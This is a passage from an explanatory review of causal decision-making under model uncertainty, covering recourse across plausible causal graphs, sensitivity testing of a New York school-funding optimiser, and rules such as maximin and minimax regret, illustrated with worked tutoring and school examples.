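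This information about timing was useful in a test where the researchers added a variable that both the treatment and the outcome affect, which an analyst should not adjust for. When they forced a simple method to adjust for it, the intervals became narrower but contained the true effect only 82% of the time. Their own method avoided the variable because the data marked it as coming after the treatment, and its intervals contained the true effect over 99% of the time.

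In records from a job-training programme, the intervals for the effect on earnings averaged about $37,000 wide, compared with $75,000 and $82,000 for two methods that did not use the graph. Even the narrower intervals were too wide to show who would benefit most from training. On a dataset about protein signalling in cells, the graph-weighted intervals were wider than those of the simpler methods.

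### Choosing an action across graphs

None of these four methods chooses an intervention. Valério and colleagues audit an existing predictor, while Russell and colleagues train new ones, as does Chikahara. Singh and colleagues estimate treatment effects, which an optimiser could use, but they don't measure fairness.

In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) choose actions that work under several plausible graphs. They study recourse, the task of finding the change that takes a person the least effort and reverses a classifier's unfavourable decision. In their example, a bank has turned down a mortgage applicant, and the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt directly takes slightly more effort, but it works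 under both graphs because it no longer matters whether savings affect debt or debt affects savings.

The researchers start from a list of equivalent graphs and fit flexible equations to each one. An action passes under a graph if the applicant's predicted score after the action exceeds the approval threshold by at least two standard deviations of the model's uncertainty. The strict method looks for the least demanding action that passes under every graph. The weighted method also accepts an action that passes under only some of the graphs, as long as their total weight is high enough. Every graph gets the same weight unless the analyst has a reason to weight them differently.

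The table compares these methods with choosing one graph at random for each person. Each entry gives the number of actions that worked and the number recommended, for 1,000 simulated people. The weighted method required 80% of the weight in the first two settings and 50% for the loans.

| Setting | One random graph | Strict method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, 6 graphs | 557 of 945 | 896 of 906 | 882 of 925 |
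| 20 variables, 20 graphs | 181 of 433 | 251 of 341 | 184 of 436 |
| Loans with no direct change to savings, 8 graphs | 121 of 143 | 17 of 19 | 186 of 202 |

With three variables, both methods worked far better than relying on one graph. With 20 variables, relaxing the strict requirement raised the number of recommendations from 341 to 436, but the number of people who actually succeeded fell from 251 to 184. The weighted method did no better than choosing a graph at random.

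The structure of the 20-variable problem helps explain this failure. The variables form a chain, and people could change only the two at its ends. Changing the variable at the start of the chain affects all the others in the true graph but none of them in the other 19 graphs. A method that requires agreement among only 16 graphs can therefore ignore the true one. The success rate had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across the ten simulated systems, so in most systems either nearly all or nearly none of the weighted method's recommendations must have worked.

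All 436 recommendations passed a second check with fresh samples from the fitted models. The check used the same graphs and the same 80% requirement, so passing it was not evidence that the recommendations would work. Only 229 of the strict method's 341 recommendations passed again under every graph, but more of them worked in reality.

The strict method has the opposite weakness, because a single implausible graph can make it reject a good action. In the loan problem, it found an action for only 19 people, while the weighted method helped over ten times as many people succeed. Li and colleagues also built an example with 100 people in which they added candidate graphs one at a time. The strict method helped everyone when the list had 15 graphs, 38 people when it had 18, and nobody when it had all 20. The weighted method still helped 95 people with the full list, and all of its actions worked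 under the true graph. The researchers chose the classifier and the order of the graphs to produce this decline, so the example doesn't show how often such a decline would occur.

Averaging over graphs did much worse in one test on three-variable systems with known equations. The researchers accepted any action whose average score across the graphs was above the threshold. Nearly everyone got a recommendation, but only 4% of the recommendations worked, compared with 84% for the weighted method and 100% for the strict method. An action can have a high average because it does extremely well under one wrong graph. With 20 variables, averaging did about as well as the weighted method. The three-variable result supports Russell and colleagues' objection to averaging, and is a reason to be cautious about giving an optimiser effects averaged across graphs.

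Recourse is simpler than choosing schools because one person's action doesn't use up another's budget or affect another's result. The classifier that decides the outcome is also a known formula, whereas the equation for exam-taking is an estimate. Li and colleagues don't compare groups. If the graphs disagree more about one group's circumstances than another's, the strict method will leave more of that group without a recommendation.

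### Missing graphs, long lists and doubtful weights

Li and colleagues always included the true graph in their lists, but a list built from a discovery algorithm's result may omit it, even if the list includes every graph equivalent to that result. In the heart-failure data, PC missed 20 of the benchmark's 27 connections. Equivalent graphs connect the same pairs of variables, so every graph in the class PC found lacks those 20. Resampling can recover some missing connections, but it reuses the same records, so a connection that is weak in those records will be absent from most resampled graphs too. A hidden common cause can also make every graph on the list wrong. Russell and colleagues can include one in their hand-made models, as they did with the law students' knowledge, but the other four methods assume there isn't one.

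The list can also become too long to use. A chain of 20 variables has only 20 equivalent graphs, but ten variables all connected to each other have 3,628,800, one for each possible order. An analyst may not need all of them. To estimate the effect of one variable in a model without hidden confounding, it is enough to know which other variables directly affect it. In the ten-variable example, there are only 2⁹ = 512 such sets to consider. Li and colleagues suggest adapting an existing method that uses this shortcut, but their own programs fit and check every graph.

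Weights remain assumptions even when they come from data. In a separate test with 500 people, Li and colleagues required 80% of the total weight and varied how they distributed it across 20 graphs:

| Weights | Recommended | Really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 205 | 162 |
| 80% on the true graph | 236 | 236 |
| 80% on a wrong graph that exaggerates benefits | 258 | 38 |

The misleading weights produced the most recommendations but the fewest successes. The researchers deliberately chose a wrong graph that would be especially harmful, but an analyst who didn't know the true graph would have seen only that these weights appeared to help the most people.

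Li and colleagues suggest weighting each graph by how often it appears across resampled datasets. A drawback is that a dataset that leads to a larger equivalence class contributes more graphs to the pool. In the simulated audit by Valério and colleagues, the nine fully connected results would supply 17% of the graphs. If the explanation of the counts given earlier is right, only 36% of the unrestricted graphs contained the true arrow from the protected attribute to X₁, so a method that required half of the total weight could ignore all the graphs that contained it.

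## How is the sensitivity of a whole policy tested?

Bynum and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their results for the New York schools were sensitive to their modelling choices and to "the accuracy and fit of each causal model". They left a rigorous sensitivity analysis to later work, and nobody seems to have published one for the schools since. Methods for hidden confounding or uncertain graphs usually keep the rest of the model fixed. But the list of schools a city chooses for an intervention depends on many other modelling choices, and several of them could be wrong at once.

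In *Counterfactuals for the Future*, the same researchers (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2022) later asked whether an optimiser should assume that the unrecorded influences on a person stay the same from one year to the next, though they did not test this on the schools. In one of their examples, four people have outcomes of 1, 2, 1 and 2, and a programme can help two of them, adding one point to each outcome. The only recorded feature separates the first two people from the last two. If a rule can use only that feature, the best rule helps the first two, which leaves outcomes of 2, 3, 1 and 2. If the unrecorded influences persist, the optimiser can instead help the two people who had a 1, and everyone ends up with a 2.

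In another example, the settings stated by Bynum and colleagues imply a variance in outcomes of 51.0 before an intervention and about 48.3 after it. A forecast that wrongly assumes newly drawn influences would therefore miss only a small reduction in inequality. They report a much larger error, with a forecast variance of 51.1 after the intervention and an actual variance of 9.36, but replacing old influences with new ones of the same size can't raise the variance fivefold.

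### Re-optimising under every model

A test of the whole policy has four steps:

1. List the uncertain modelling choices and the plausible alternatives for each. According to *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper on these methods, they can include the model's structure, assumptions and constraints as well as its parameters.
2. For each combination of choices, refit the equations to the data and run the optimiser again. This gives one recommended list per model.
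3. Use every model to predict the result of every list, including the lists that other models recommended.
4. Compare the lists and their predicted results.

Scoring only the original list under new models would show how its forecast changes, but not whether a better list exists. Re-optimising would show that the lists differ, but the third step is needed to measure how much benefit the city would lose by choosing the wrong one.

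*An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) tried 216 combinations of triggers and schedules for a simulated intervention. It counted a change in the gap between groups as robust only if the 95% interval excluded zero. These combinations varied only the intervention, so testing the model as well would require refitting it under different assumptions.

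### An example with four schools

Suppose a city can fund courses at two of four schools, and the gains simply add up because the schools don't share students. Three models fit the records about equally well, but predict different gains in exam-taking, in points:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |

The best pair is A and B under model 1, A and C under model 2, and B and C under model 3. If the city chooses A and B but model 2 is right, it gains 5 points when it could have gained 7, so its regret is 2 points. The table gives the regret of each recommended pair under each model.

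| Funded schools | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

**Selection frequency** is the share of models under which a school gets a grant. It is two thirds for A, B and C, and zero for D. The city can rule out D, but the frequencies don't help it choose among A, B and C. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes a related yes-or-no measure called top-k ambiguity, which is whether any model in a set of nearly equally good ones would place a person among the top k predictions.

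Selection frequency also depends on which models the analyst includes. If the analyst added two near-copies of model 1, the frequencies of A and B would rise to four fifths and that of C would fall to two fifths, despite no new evidence about the schools. The largest regrets would hardly change, but adding a single implausible model could raise them.

**Overlap** is the share of schools that two lists have in common. Any two of the recommended pairs share one school, so their overlap is 50%. Overlap can make a disagreement look more serious than it is. If B's gain under model 2 were 2.9 instead of 1, A and C would still be the best pair under that model, and the overlap with model 1's list would still be 50%. But under model 2, choosing A and B would then give only 0.1 points less than choosing A and C. A changed list matters little for total benefit when the swapped schools have nearly equal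 gains, though it still matters to the students at those schools.

**The smallest error that changes the choice** depends on the gap between the last school on the list and the best one left off. Under model 1, B leads C by 1 point, so errors of half a point in opposite directions would make them tie. The lead is 2 points under model 2 and half a point under model 3, so a recommendation based on model 3 is the easiest to overturn.

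**The rate of broken constraints** is the share of models under which a list breaks the fairness limit. Suppose the limit on privilege is 4 points, and funding A gives that school a privilege of 3 points under models 1 and 2 but 5 points under model 3. Either pair that includes A then breaks the limit under one model in three, by 1 point. If B and C always have low privilege, the pair of them never breaks the limit, but it has the largest regret.

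The analyst should report broken constraints alongside regret, because a list that breaks them can have more total benefit than any permitted list. Its regret relative to the best permitted list would then be negative, so the violation would look like an advantage.

Modelling choices can change how public funding is allocated. California, for example, uses CalEnviroScreen, an index of environmental and social burdens, to designate neighbourhoods that qualify for certain public funds. In *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (2023), Huynh, Chin and colleagues found that 16% of census tracts could change designation under different subjective model decisions. In *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024), they estimated that designation increased funding by 104%, or about $2.08 billion over four years. These figures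 measure how much money depends on the index, but not regret, because the index doesn't predict how much each neighbourhood would benefit.

### Changing several choices at once

Analysts often change one modelling choice, look at the result, and change it back before trying the next. This can miss joint effects. Suppose the city starts with model 1, where B gains 3 points and C gains 2. Allowing students to attend more neighbouring schools would raise C's gain to 2.6, and measuring travel time instead of distance would lower B's gain to 2.4. Either change alone leaves B ahead, so testing them one at a time would show no change in the list. Making both changes puts C ahead, so the grant moves from B to C.

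Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, accept one-at-a-time tests only for linear models. In the example, the two changes affect the gains without interacting. But the choice of school isn't linear in the gains, because it switches abruptly when C overtakes B. So a one-at-a-time test can be inadequate for an optimiser's choice even when the equation behind that choice is linear.

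Changing one input at a time tests a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible combinations of three inputs as a cube. Starting from the centre and changing one input at a time reaches only points within a sphere that fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 34% tested sensitivity one input at a time, while 41% used global methods. The rest had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis.

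Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and then works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each. The first-order index of an input x is

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

where y is the result. It is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst knew the right value of x. In the example with B and C, let y be 1 if C gets the grant and 0 if B does, and suppose the two versions of each modelling choice are equally likely. C wins in only one of the four combinations, so the variance of y is 3/16. Knowing the right number of neighbouring schools would reduce it by 1/16 on average, which gives an index of one third. The index for the distance measure is also one third, and the remaining third comes from their interaction.

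The total index of a choice is its own effect plus its interactions with other choices, which here comes to two thirds for both. If a choice's total index is near zero, the analyst can fix that choice at one value and focus elsewhere.

Interactions between modelling choices can account for most of the variation in social research results. In an earlier study, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Their recorded research decisions explained only 5% of the variation in the 1,261 results they reported. Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025) simulated that study in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, sampling 8,192 combinations of 14 modelling choices from about 2.7 million possible models. The choice of country explained about 23% of the variance on its own, and the measure of policy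 support another 7%. Interactions between pairs of choices explained 18%, and interactions among three or more explained the remaining 52%.

These shares depend on which combinations the analyst allows. The simulated effects ranged from −2 to 4, compared with −0.57 to 1.30 among the teams. The researchers attribute the wider range to more thorough sampling, but the extra combinations may include some that no team would have defended. Before sampling, an analyst testing a school policy should remove combinations that make no sense.

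The analyst also has to choose a numerical result to decompose, because the policy is a list of schools rather than a number. The result could be the regret of the city's preferred list, its overlap with each new list, or whether a particular school gets a grant. The decompositions may differ, because a modelling choice can change many schools on the list but barely affect regret.

### A design for the New York schools

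A test of the New York model could start with five choices:

| Choice | Version used by Bynum and colleagues | Alternatives to try |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | Five nearest schools | Three or eight |
| Distance weighting | Inverse distance | Inverse travel time, or equal weight for all neighbours |
| Functional form | Only the best nearby course counts | A second course adds a smaller benefit, or effects level off at high rates |
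| Outcome | Taking the SAT or ACT | College entry |
| Grouping | Seven racial categories | Fourteen groups by race and gender |

These give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 models. The optimiser would run 108 times, and scoring every list under every model would take 11,664 further calculations, which are easy because the lists are already fixed. The optimisation may be much harder with eight neighbours, because the number of grant patterns around each school rises from 64 to 512.

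For each model, the analyst would refit the equations before running the optimiser. Keeping the old coefficients would exaggerate the effect of some changes. For example, if every distance weight were doubled, refitting would halve the calculus coefficients and leave the predictions unchanged. Without refitting, the predicted benefit of a course would double.

A study of power grids supports including the distance weighting and the outcome in the sensitivity test. *Beyond Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) assigned census tracts to nearby points on the transmission grid in a case study on planning wildfire protection. It warns that assigning people to the grid differently, or using a different index of vulnerability, could change where the investment should go.

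Experiments could narrow down the number of neighbours. *Detecting Treatment Interference under the K-Nearest-Neighbors Interference Model* (2022) discusses a trial in 56 New Jersey schools, of which 28 were chosen at random to receive an anti-conflict programme. Only some students in those schools took part directly, so researchers could study whether the programme also affected their peers. The city would need a similar trial that varied which nearby schools offered calculus.

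The analyst should report results separately for each outcome and grouping before combining them, because these choices partly express what the city wants to achieve. More data could show how far students travel, but not whether the city should care about gaps between men and women. So if a list does badly under the 14-group version, the city may not have made a factual error.

Regrets are also hard to compare across these versions because disparity is the sum of 21 gaps for seven groups and 91 gaps for 14. Dividing each regret by the largest reduction in disparity possible under its model would put them on a common scale, but the ratio becomes unstable if no list can reduce disparity by much.

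#### Separating modelling choices from noise

Some of the differences between lists would come from noisy coefficients. To measure this, the analyst could repeatedly resample the school records, refit the same model, and optimise over all 490 real schools. Neighbouring schools share students, so resampling whole neighbourhoods would be better than resampling single schools. If lists from resampled data differ as much as the published lists for seven and 14 groups do, noise alone could explain why the grouping seemed to matter.

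Overlap also has to be compared with chance. Two random lists of 100 schools out of 490 would share about 20, so an overlap of 25 would be little better than chance. Likewise, a school with a selection frequency near 20% is chosen about as often as it would be at random.

The analyst also has to decide whether each school's unexplained results carry over to the next year, an assumption that Bynum and colleagues examined in 2022. If they do, the optimiser starts from the observed exam-taking rates instead of the fitted ones. If this doesn't change the ranking of the groups, it shifts the disparity by the same amount for every list of schools, so the optimiser recommends the same schools.

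For the list with the no-harm rule, the analyst would count the models under which any group's rate falls and record how far it falls. Some models may have no list that satisfies a privilege limit. The analyst should report how many such models there are, because leaving them out would make the limit look easier to meet than it is.

The analyst could find the smallest error that matters by reducing the estimated effect of calculus for one group in small steps and re-optimising after each step. Group F (American Indian or Alaska Native students) would be a good group to start with, because its large predicted gain is estimated from few students. The analyst would then record the first step at which the list changes and the first at which keeping the original list would lose, say, a tenth of the achievable reduction in disparity. The list might change long before the loss reached that level.

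#### What the set of models leaves out

All 108 models would use the same observational records, so hidden confounding could bias them all in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it. Saltelli and colleagues stress that a sensitivity analysis doesn't cover uncertainty in assumptions that are held fixed. The analyst could also try several plausible causal graphs and, in a version that allows for interference, several values of Λ (the limit on hidden confounding).

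The analyst should also choose the alternative models before seeing any lists. Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs to get a more convenient result. A city that already favours certain schools could drop the models that disagree with its list to make it look robust, and an opponent could add implausible models to make it look fragile.

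## How should one choose an intervention when the model cannot be checked?

A city can run every available check and still have two causal models that fit its records equally well but recommend different programmes. In the earlier example, tutoring raises exam-taking by 0.30 if tutoring improves grades, and by nothing if good grades lead to tutoring. Counselling raises it by 0.15 either way. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes three prominent rules for such a choice:

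- **Averaging:** give each model a probability and choose the option with the highest expected benefit.
- **The worst-case rule (maximin):** choose the option whose lowest possible benefit is highest.
- **Minimum regret (minimax regret):** choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another does at least as well under every model and better under some. This rule doesn't help here, because each programme is better under one graph.

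| Use of the budget | Benefit if tutoring improves grades | Benefit if grades lead to tutoring | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on tutoring | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| All on counselling | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Half on each | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Averaging over the graphs selects tutoring if the graph in which it improves grades has a probability above one half. The worst-case rule selects counselling. Minimising the maximum regret gives an equal split if benefits are proportional to spending. If tutoring's benefit lies between L and H, and counselling's benefit is known to be c, between L and H, Manski's formula for tutoring's share of the budget becomes (H − c)/(H − L), which is one half in this example.

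The split loses its advantage if half-sized programmes work badly. For example, if half the money bought only a third of each programme's benefit, the split's largest regret would be 0.15, the same as that of spending everything on one programme.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

The main theoretical argument for averaging comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as if maximising expected benefit under some set of probabilities. Manski replies that these probabilities are mathematical constructs that describe a pattern of choices and need not relate to reality. A city that wants good results still has to find probabilities it can believe.

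In the tutoring example, the records can't provide probabilities for the two graphs, because both fit equally well. Giving every graph the same weight makes the choice depend on which graphs the analyst includes. A third graph, in which exam-taking affects grades and grades affect tutoring, would fit the same records. An analyst who forgot that timing rules it out would give tutoring a one-in-three chance of working instead of one in two, and would switch to counselling.

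A defender of averaging can answer that a rough probability is often enough. The city only needs to know whether the probability is above one half, and a mistake close to that point has little effect. If the right probability is 0.6 and the city acts on 0.4, expected exam-taking is 0.03 lower than it would have been with the right probability.

Manski also examines a defence of averaging from climate science, where the average of many models has often matched past observations better than the individual models do on average. Algebra alone can produce this result. Averaging the two forecasts for tutoring gives 0.15, which is wrong under both graphs. Its squared error is 0.0225 whichever graph is right, while the squared errors of the two original forecasts average 0.045. The averaged forecast therefore has the lower squared error in this comparison, even though it gives no information about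 which graph is right.

### Preparing for the worst case

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) traces the general theory of minimising the worst case to Abraham Wald in 1950 and Savage in 1951. This approach requires no probabilities and gives a guarantee that holds under every model on the list.

The worst-case guarantee depends heavily on which models are on the list. Suppose someone adds a model in which counselling takes students out of class and lowers exam-taking by 0.05, while tutoring has no effect. The worst case for counselling is now −0.05 and the worst case for tutoring is still zero, so the city switches to tutoring. If the city averaged over the models instead, giving the new one a probability of 1% would lower counselling's expected benefit only from 0.15 to 0.148.

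The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a version of the worst-case rule that limits the list of models. In their 2008 book *Robustness*, which adapts methods from control engineering, a decision-maker starts with one model and considers only alternatives that would be hard to distinguish from it statistically. This excludes many far-fetched models, but it can't exclude either tutoring graph, because no amount of the city's data could tell the two apart.

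A strict worst-case rule can also make evidence useless. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a broad class of problems, following this rule means keeping the status quo regardless of the data. To see why, suppose the status quo has a known value of zero and the new policy might do harm. Because data are noisy, any plan that sometimes adopts the policy might adopt it when it is harmful. If the policy is harmful, the plan's expected value is therefore below zero. Never adopting the policy guarantees zero, so it has the better worst case.

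Opocher describes a possible compromise in which one looks at the data first and then considers only the worst case among the possibilities the data have not ruled out. Jin and colleagues do something similar with their bounds for hidden confounding.

### How caution can preserve inequality

Suppose tutoring reaches 80% of students in one group and 20% in another. The analyst knows only that tutoring changes a student's chance of taking the exams by between −5 and 15 percentage points, and that the effect is the same in both groups. If the true effect is 10 points, unequal access creates a 6-point gap between the groups.

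Jin and colleagues prove that maximising the worst-case gain over a baseline means keeping the baseline whenever the bounds on the effect include zero. If the baseline is the current arrangement, tutoring access stays at 80% for the first group and 20% for the second. If the baseline is no tutoring, the rule ends tutoring for everyone. If tutoring's true effect were 10 points, ending it would close the gap by lowering the first group's average by 8 points and the second group's by 2.

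If the city instead minimized regret, with enough money and no other constraints, it would tutor 75% of each group, since 15/(15 + 5) = 0.75. This would close the gap, but some students in the first group would lose their places.

Caution about hidden confounding can quickly lead back to existing behaviour, as it did with the job-training data. Jin and colleagues used an optimiser to choose a policy that could require training, forbid it or leave the choice to the applicant. Assuming no hidden confounding, the policy required training for 93.5% of applicants and forbade it for the rest. With Λ, the limit on hidden confounding, set to only 1.5, it left the choice to 98.5% of applicants. People who decline training may have childcare responsibilities, health problems or no transport, and leaving the choice to them does not remove those barriers.

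An earlier minimum-regret rule would have assigned training to about 96% of the same applicants, while the rule based on worst-case gain assigned it to almost none of them at Λ = 1.5. The two rules also used different bounds, which may explain part of the difference.

A cautious policy can also direct a subsidised programme towards a disadvantaged group. In the Head Start study, the robust policy assigned between 5.1% and 7.6% of children to Head Start, all of whom came from lower-income families and had mothers with low test scores. The policy that assumed no hidden confounding sent disadvantaged children to other preschools, which charge tuition.

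Significance tests can introduce the same kind of caution without anyone choosing it. Manski notes that researchers conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a useless innovation but a 10% to 20% chance of rejecting a useful one. For small groups, the chance of rejecting a useful one can be much higher. Suppose a calculus course raises exam-taking by 3 points in two groups, and the standard error is 0.5 points for the large group and 2 for the small one. A city that requires significance at the 5% level would almost always fund the course for the large group, but only 32% of the time for the small group.

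#### No-harm rules and other replies

A city can be cautious about harming people without assuming that doing nothing is safe. One way is to set a constraint on harm, as Bynum and colleagues did with their no-harm rule, and reduce inequality as far as that constraint allows. Measuring harm against each group's present position prevents a gain for one group from offsetting a loss for another.

But if the rule forbids harm under every plausible model, it brings back the original problem. In the example with 80% and 20% access, expanding tutoring for the second group would harm that group if tutoring's effect were −5 points. Moving places from the first group would harm the first group if the effect were positive. The rule would therefore allow only the unequal arrangement.

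The rule is less rigid if it allows a small possible loss. For example, if it lets a group lose up to 1 point in the worst case, the city can raise the second group's access from 20% to 40%. If the true effect is 10 points, this narrows the gap from 6 points to 4. A disadvantaged group should have as much say as the analyst in how much risk to accept on its behalf.

Another approach is to include inequality in the objective. Zambrano (2025), in *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, replaces average benefit with an "egalitarian equivalent", the outcome that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Suppose two equal groups have exam-taking rates of 24% and 40%. The average is 32%, but someone who dislikes inequality might consider these rates no better than a rate of 30% for everyone. Zambrano derives versions of all three decision rules for this objective.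 An option that leaves the gap in place then has a lower value, but uncertainty about how to close the gap remains.

### The case for splitting

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) compares splitting a population between treatments to holding both stocks and bonds. Manski imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments, only one of which works. Giving everyone the same treatment saves either everyone or no one, while giving each treatment to half the population saves exactly half. He accepts that one can reasonably argue for either policy.

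His argument for splitting is stronger when people fall ill in two waves. If doctors split the first wave between treatments and learn which one works before the second, they save half the first wave and everyone in the second. If the waves are the same size, 75% of the population survives.

Regret can also be hard to interpret when nobody will ever learn which choice was best. Opocher suggests thinking of it as compensation. If the city had to compensate everyone for the benefit they lost through a wrong assignment, the largest regret would be the most it might have to pay.

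A common objection to minimizing the largest regret is that the choice can depend on options nobody chooses. Suppose the city can't split its budget, so tutoring and counselling tie with a largest regret of 0.15. Now add an online course that is worth 0.40 if tutoring improves grades and −0.20 if it doesn't. Counselling's largest regret rises to 0.25, because it falls that far short of the online course if tutoring improves grades. Tutoring's largest regret stays at 0.15, so the city chooses tutoring. The online course breaks the tie even though its own largest regret is the highest of the three. A city using this rule should decide which options are realistic before calculating regret.

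Splitting also means treating similar people differently. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" may rule this out. In the tutoring example, forcing the city to choose one programme doubles the largest regret from 0.075 to 0.15. A lottery would give every student the same chance of each programme, but some would still end up with the worse one.

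A city that chooses by minimum regret may still not get a single answer. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the bounds are wide enough, infinitely many plans minimise regret, and all of them sometimes randomise. Two of these plans can lead to very different policies from the same data. The researchers identify the one that randomises least often, which would be easier for most agencies to use.

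All three rules are also limited to the possibilities the analyst has listed. If tutoring could lower exam-taking by 0.15 and nobody had thought of this, the equal split would give tutoring too large a share. Adding that possibility to the list would reduce tutoring's share to one third.

### Would more records help?

*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* separates uncertainty that more records can reduce from uncertainty that they can't. The method has three steps:

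1. Use the sample to find the range of data distributions that could plausibly have produced it.
2. For each distribution, find the lowest and highest effects that are consistent with the causal graph.
3. Compare the resulting intervals.

Collecting more similar records might rule out an effect that lies inside only some of the intervals, but probably won't rule out one that lies inside all of them, however many records the analyst collects.

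If all the intervals lie on the same side of zero, the analyst can choose an action. If the range shared by all the intervals spans zero, more records of the same kind probably won't settle the choice, and the analyst should measure another variable or run a trial. In other cases, the method is to collect more records.

The researchers tested this on simulated data in which the treatment had a true effect of 0.236. With 1,000 records containing only the treatment and the outcome, the shared region ran from −0.26 to 0.56, so the method recommended measuring something else. Adding an instrument narrowed the region to between 0.02 and 0.44. With two instruments and 10,000 records, the widest bounds were 0.02 and 0.48, which was enough to recommend the treatment.

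That last result used a confidence level of 90%. At 95%, the lower bound was −0.02 and the choice remained undecided. The researchers suggest lowering the confidence level when the sample size is fixed, but an analyst who does so after seeing the result weakens the guarantee.

They also used records of 92,000 families to study how having a third child affects whether mothers work. The shared region for the effect ran from −0.57 to 0.36. With only 2,000 families and one instrument (whether the first two children were of the same sex), it ran from −0.33 to 0.22. Adding one useful variable therefore narrowed the range more than adding 90,000 families did. The researchers say that their bounds suggest a negative effect, in line with earlier research, but the bounds include zero, so they don't establish the direction.

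A wrong graph can change the recommended next step. In the test with extra arrows described earlier, the correct graph was enough to recommend the treatment. With one extra arrow, the shared region ran from −0.16 to 0.52, and with two it ran from −0.32 to 0.64. In both cases, an analyst following the method would have measured more variables even though the existing data were sufficient.

The researchers did not test missing arrows, which could be more dangerous. If the graph leaves out a hidden common cause, the bounds may be too narrow and the method may recommend a harmful action. The method also takes one graph as given. In the tutoring example, neither graph includes hidden confounding, so each implies an exact effect, and the method would attribute all remaining uncertainty to sample size. The analyst would have to run it under both graphs to notice that they disagree.

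### The value of a pilot

A pilot can answer a question that more records can't. Suppose the two tutoring graphs are equally likely, so either programme has an expected benefit of 0.15. If a free pilot reveals the right graph, the city can choose tutoring when it works and counselling when it doesn't. The expected benefit becomes

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.225

The pilot therefore raises the city's expected benefit by 0.075, or 50%. It adds less as the city becomes more certain. If the graph in which tutoring works already has a probability of 0.9, a perfect pilot adds only 0.015, because it will probably confirm the city's existing choice. A less accurate pilot also adds less. At even odds, one that identifies the right graph 80% of the time raises the expected benefit to 0.195.

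The pilot can be fairly small if it tests the arrow in dispute. Suppose a lottery gives 100 students one more unit of tutoring than another 100. Their grades should be 0.6 higher if tutoring improves grades and no higher if it doesn't. Under the standardised linear equations from the earlier example, a cut-off of 0.3 would identify the right graph at least 98% of the time.

A city that judges plans only by their worst case would see no value in this pilot. The guaranteed benefit is 0.15 without the pilot and stays at 0.15 with it, because tutoring may turn out not to work. Under minimum regret, however, a perfect pilot has value because it reduces the largest regret to zero.

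The pilot also has to resemble the policy that follows it. In the Perry Preschool Project, an experiment that Manski discusses in a 2009 paper, 67% of children assigned to preschool later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of the others. These figures show what would happen if preschool were compulsory or unavailable, but not what would happen if parents could choose. Without assumptions about how parents decide or how individual children respond, the graduation rate under a voluntary programme could be anywhere from 16% to 100%.

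### Errors that nobody discovers

Suppose the city chooses counselling without a pilot. Exam-taking rises by 0.15, as both graphs predicted, and the result will be the same every year. The forecasts look excellent, but they don't show whether tutoring would have been twice as effective.

If the city wrongly chooses tutoring instead, exam-taking doesn't rise and the city can see its mistake. A city that learns only from the programmes it funds will tend to correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Suppose a new course adds 3 points, an existing programme adds 2, and the first estimate of the course's effect has a standard error of 2 points. The estimate will be below 2 about 31% of the time. If the city then drops the course for good, it loses a point every year without knowing it.

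Small groups are the most exposed to this because their estimates are noisier. Also, if a school never receives a grant, there will be no evidence from its results that it deserved one.

Reiser (2022), in *Observational and Interventional Causal Learning for Regret-Minimizing Control*, tested a learner that first built a causal model from passive observations, then repeatedly intervened on the most promising variable and used the results to revise the model. In simulations, average regret was 1.0, compared with 1.2 when the learner didn't use the experimental results this way. The share of models that led to the best prediction of the target rose from 53.6% to 60.9%. It reached 84.6% when the learner received perfect information from experiments, so errors in the experimental findings probably lowered the share considerably.

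One limitation Reiser lists is that the method can't recover when an experiment wrongly suggests that one variable doesn't affect another. A city could reduce this danger by occasionally retesting programmes it has rejected, especially when the first test was small.

### Staged roll-outs

When a city can't fund every school at once, it can choose the order at random and compare the schools that have received grants with those still waiting. The lottery changes who receives grants first without reducing the number of grants, and it prevents the confounding that would arise if the best-organised schools started earliest.

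*Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* proposes a similar approach for programmes that treat one group of people after another. The planner applies minimum regret to each new cohort using what is known at the time, and splits the cohort between treatments while it is unclear which is better. The planner chooses each split to limit that cohort's own regret, so learning which treatment works better is a by-product. In the tutoring example, the city would split the first year's budget equally and then move all of it to whichever programme had worked.

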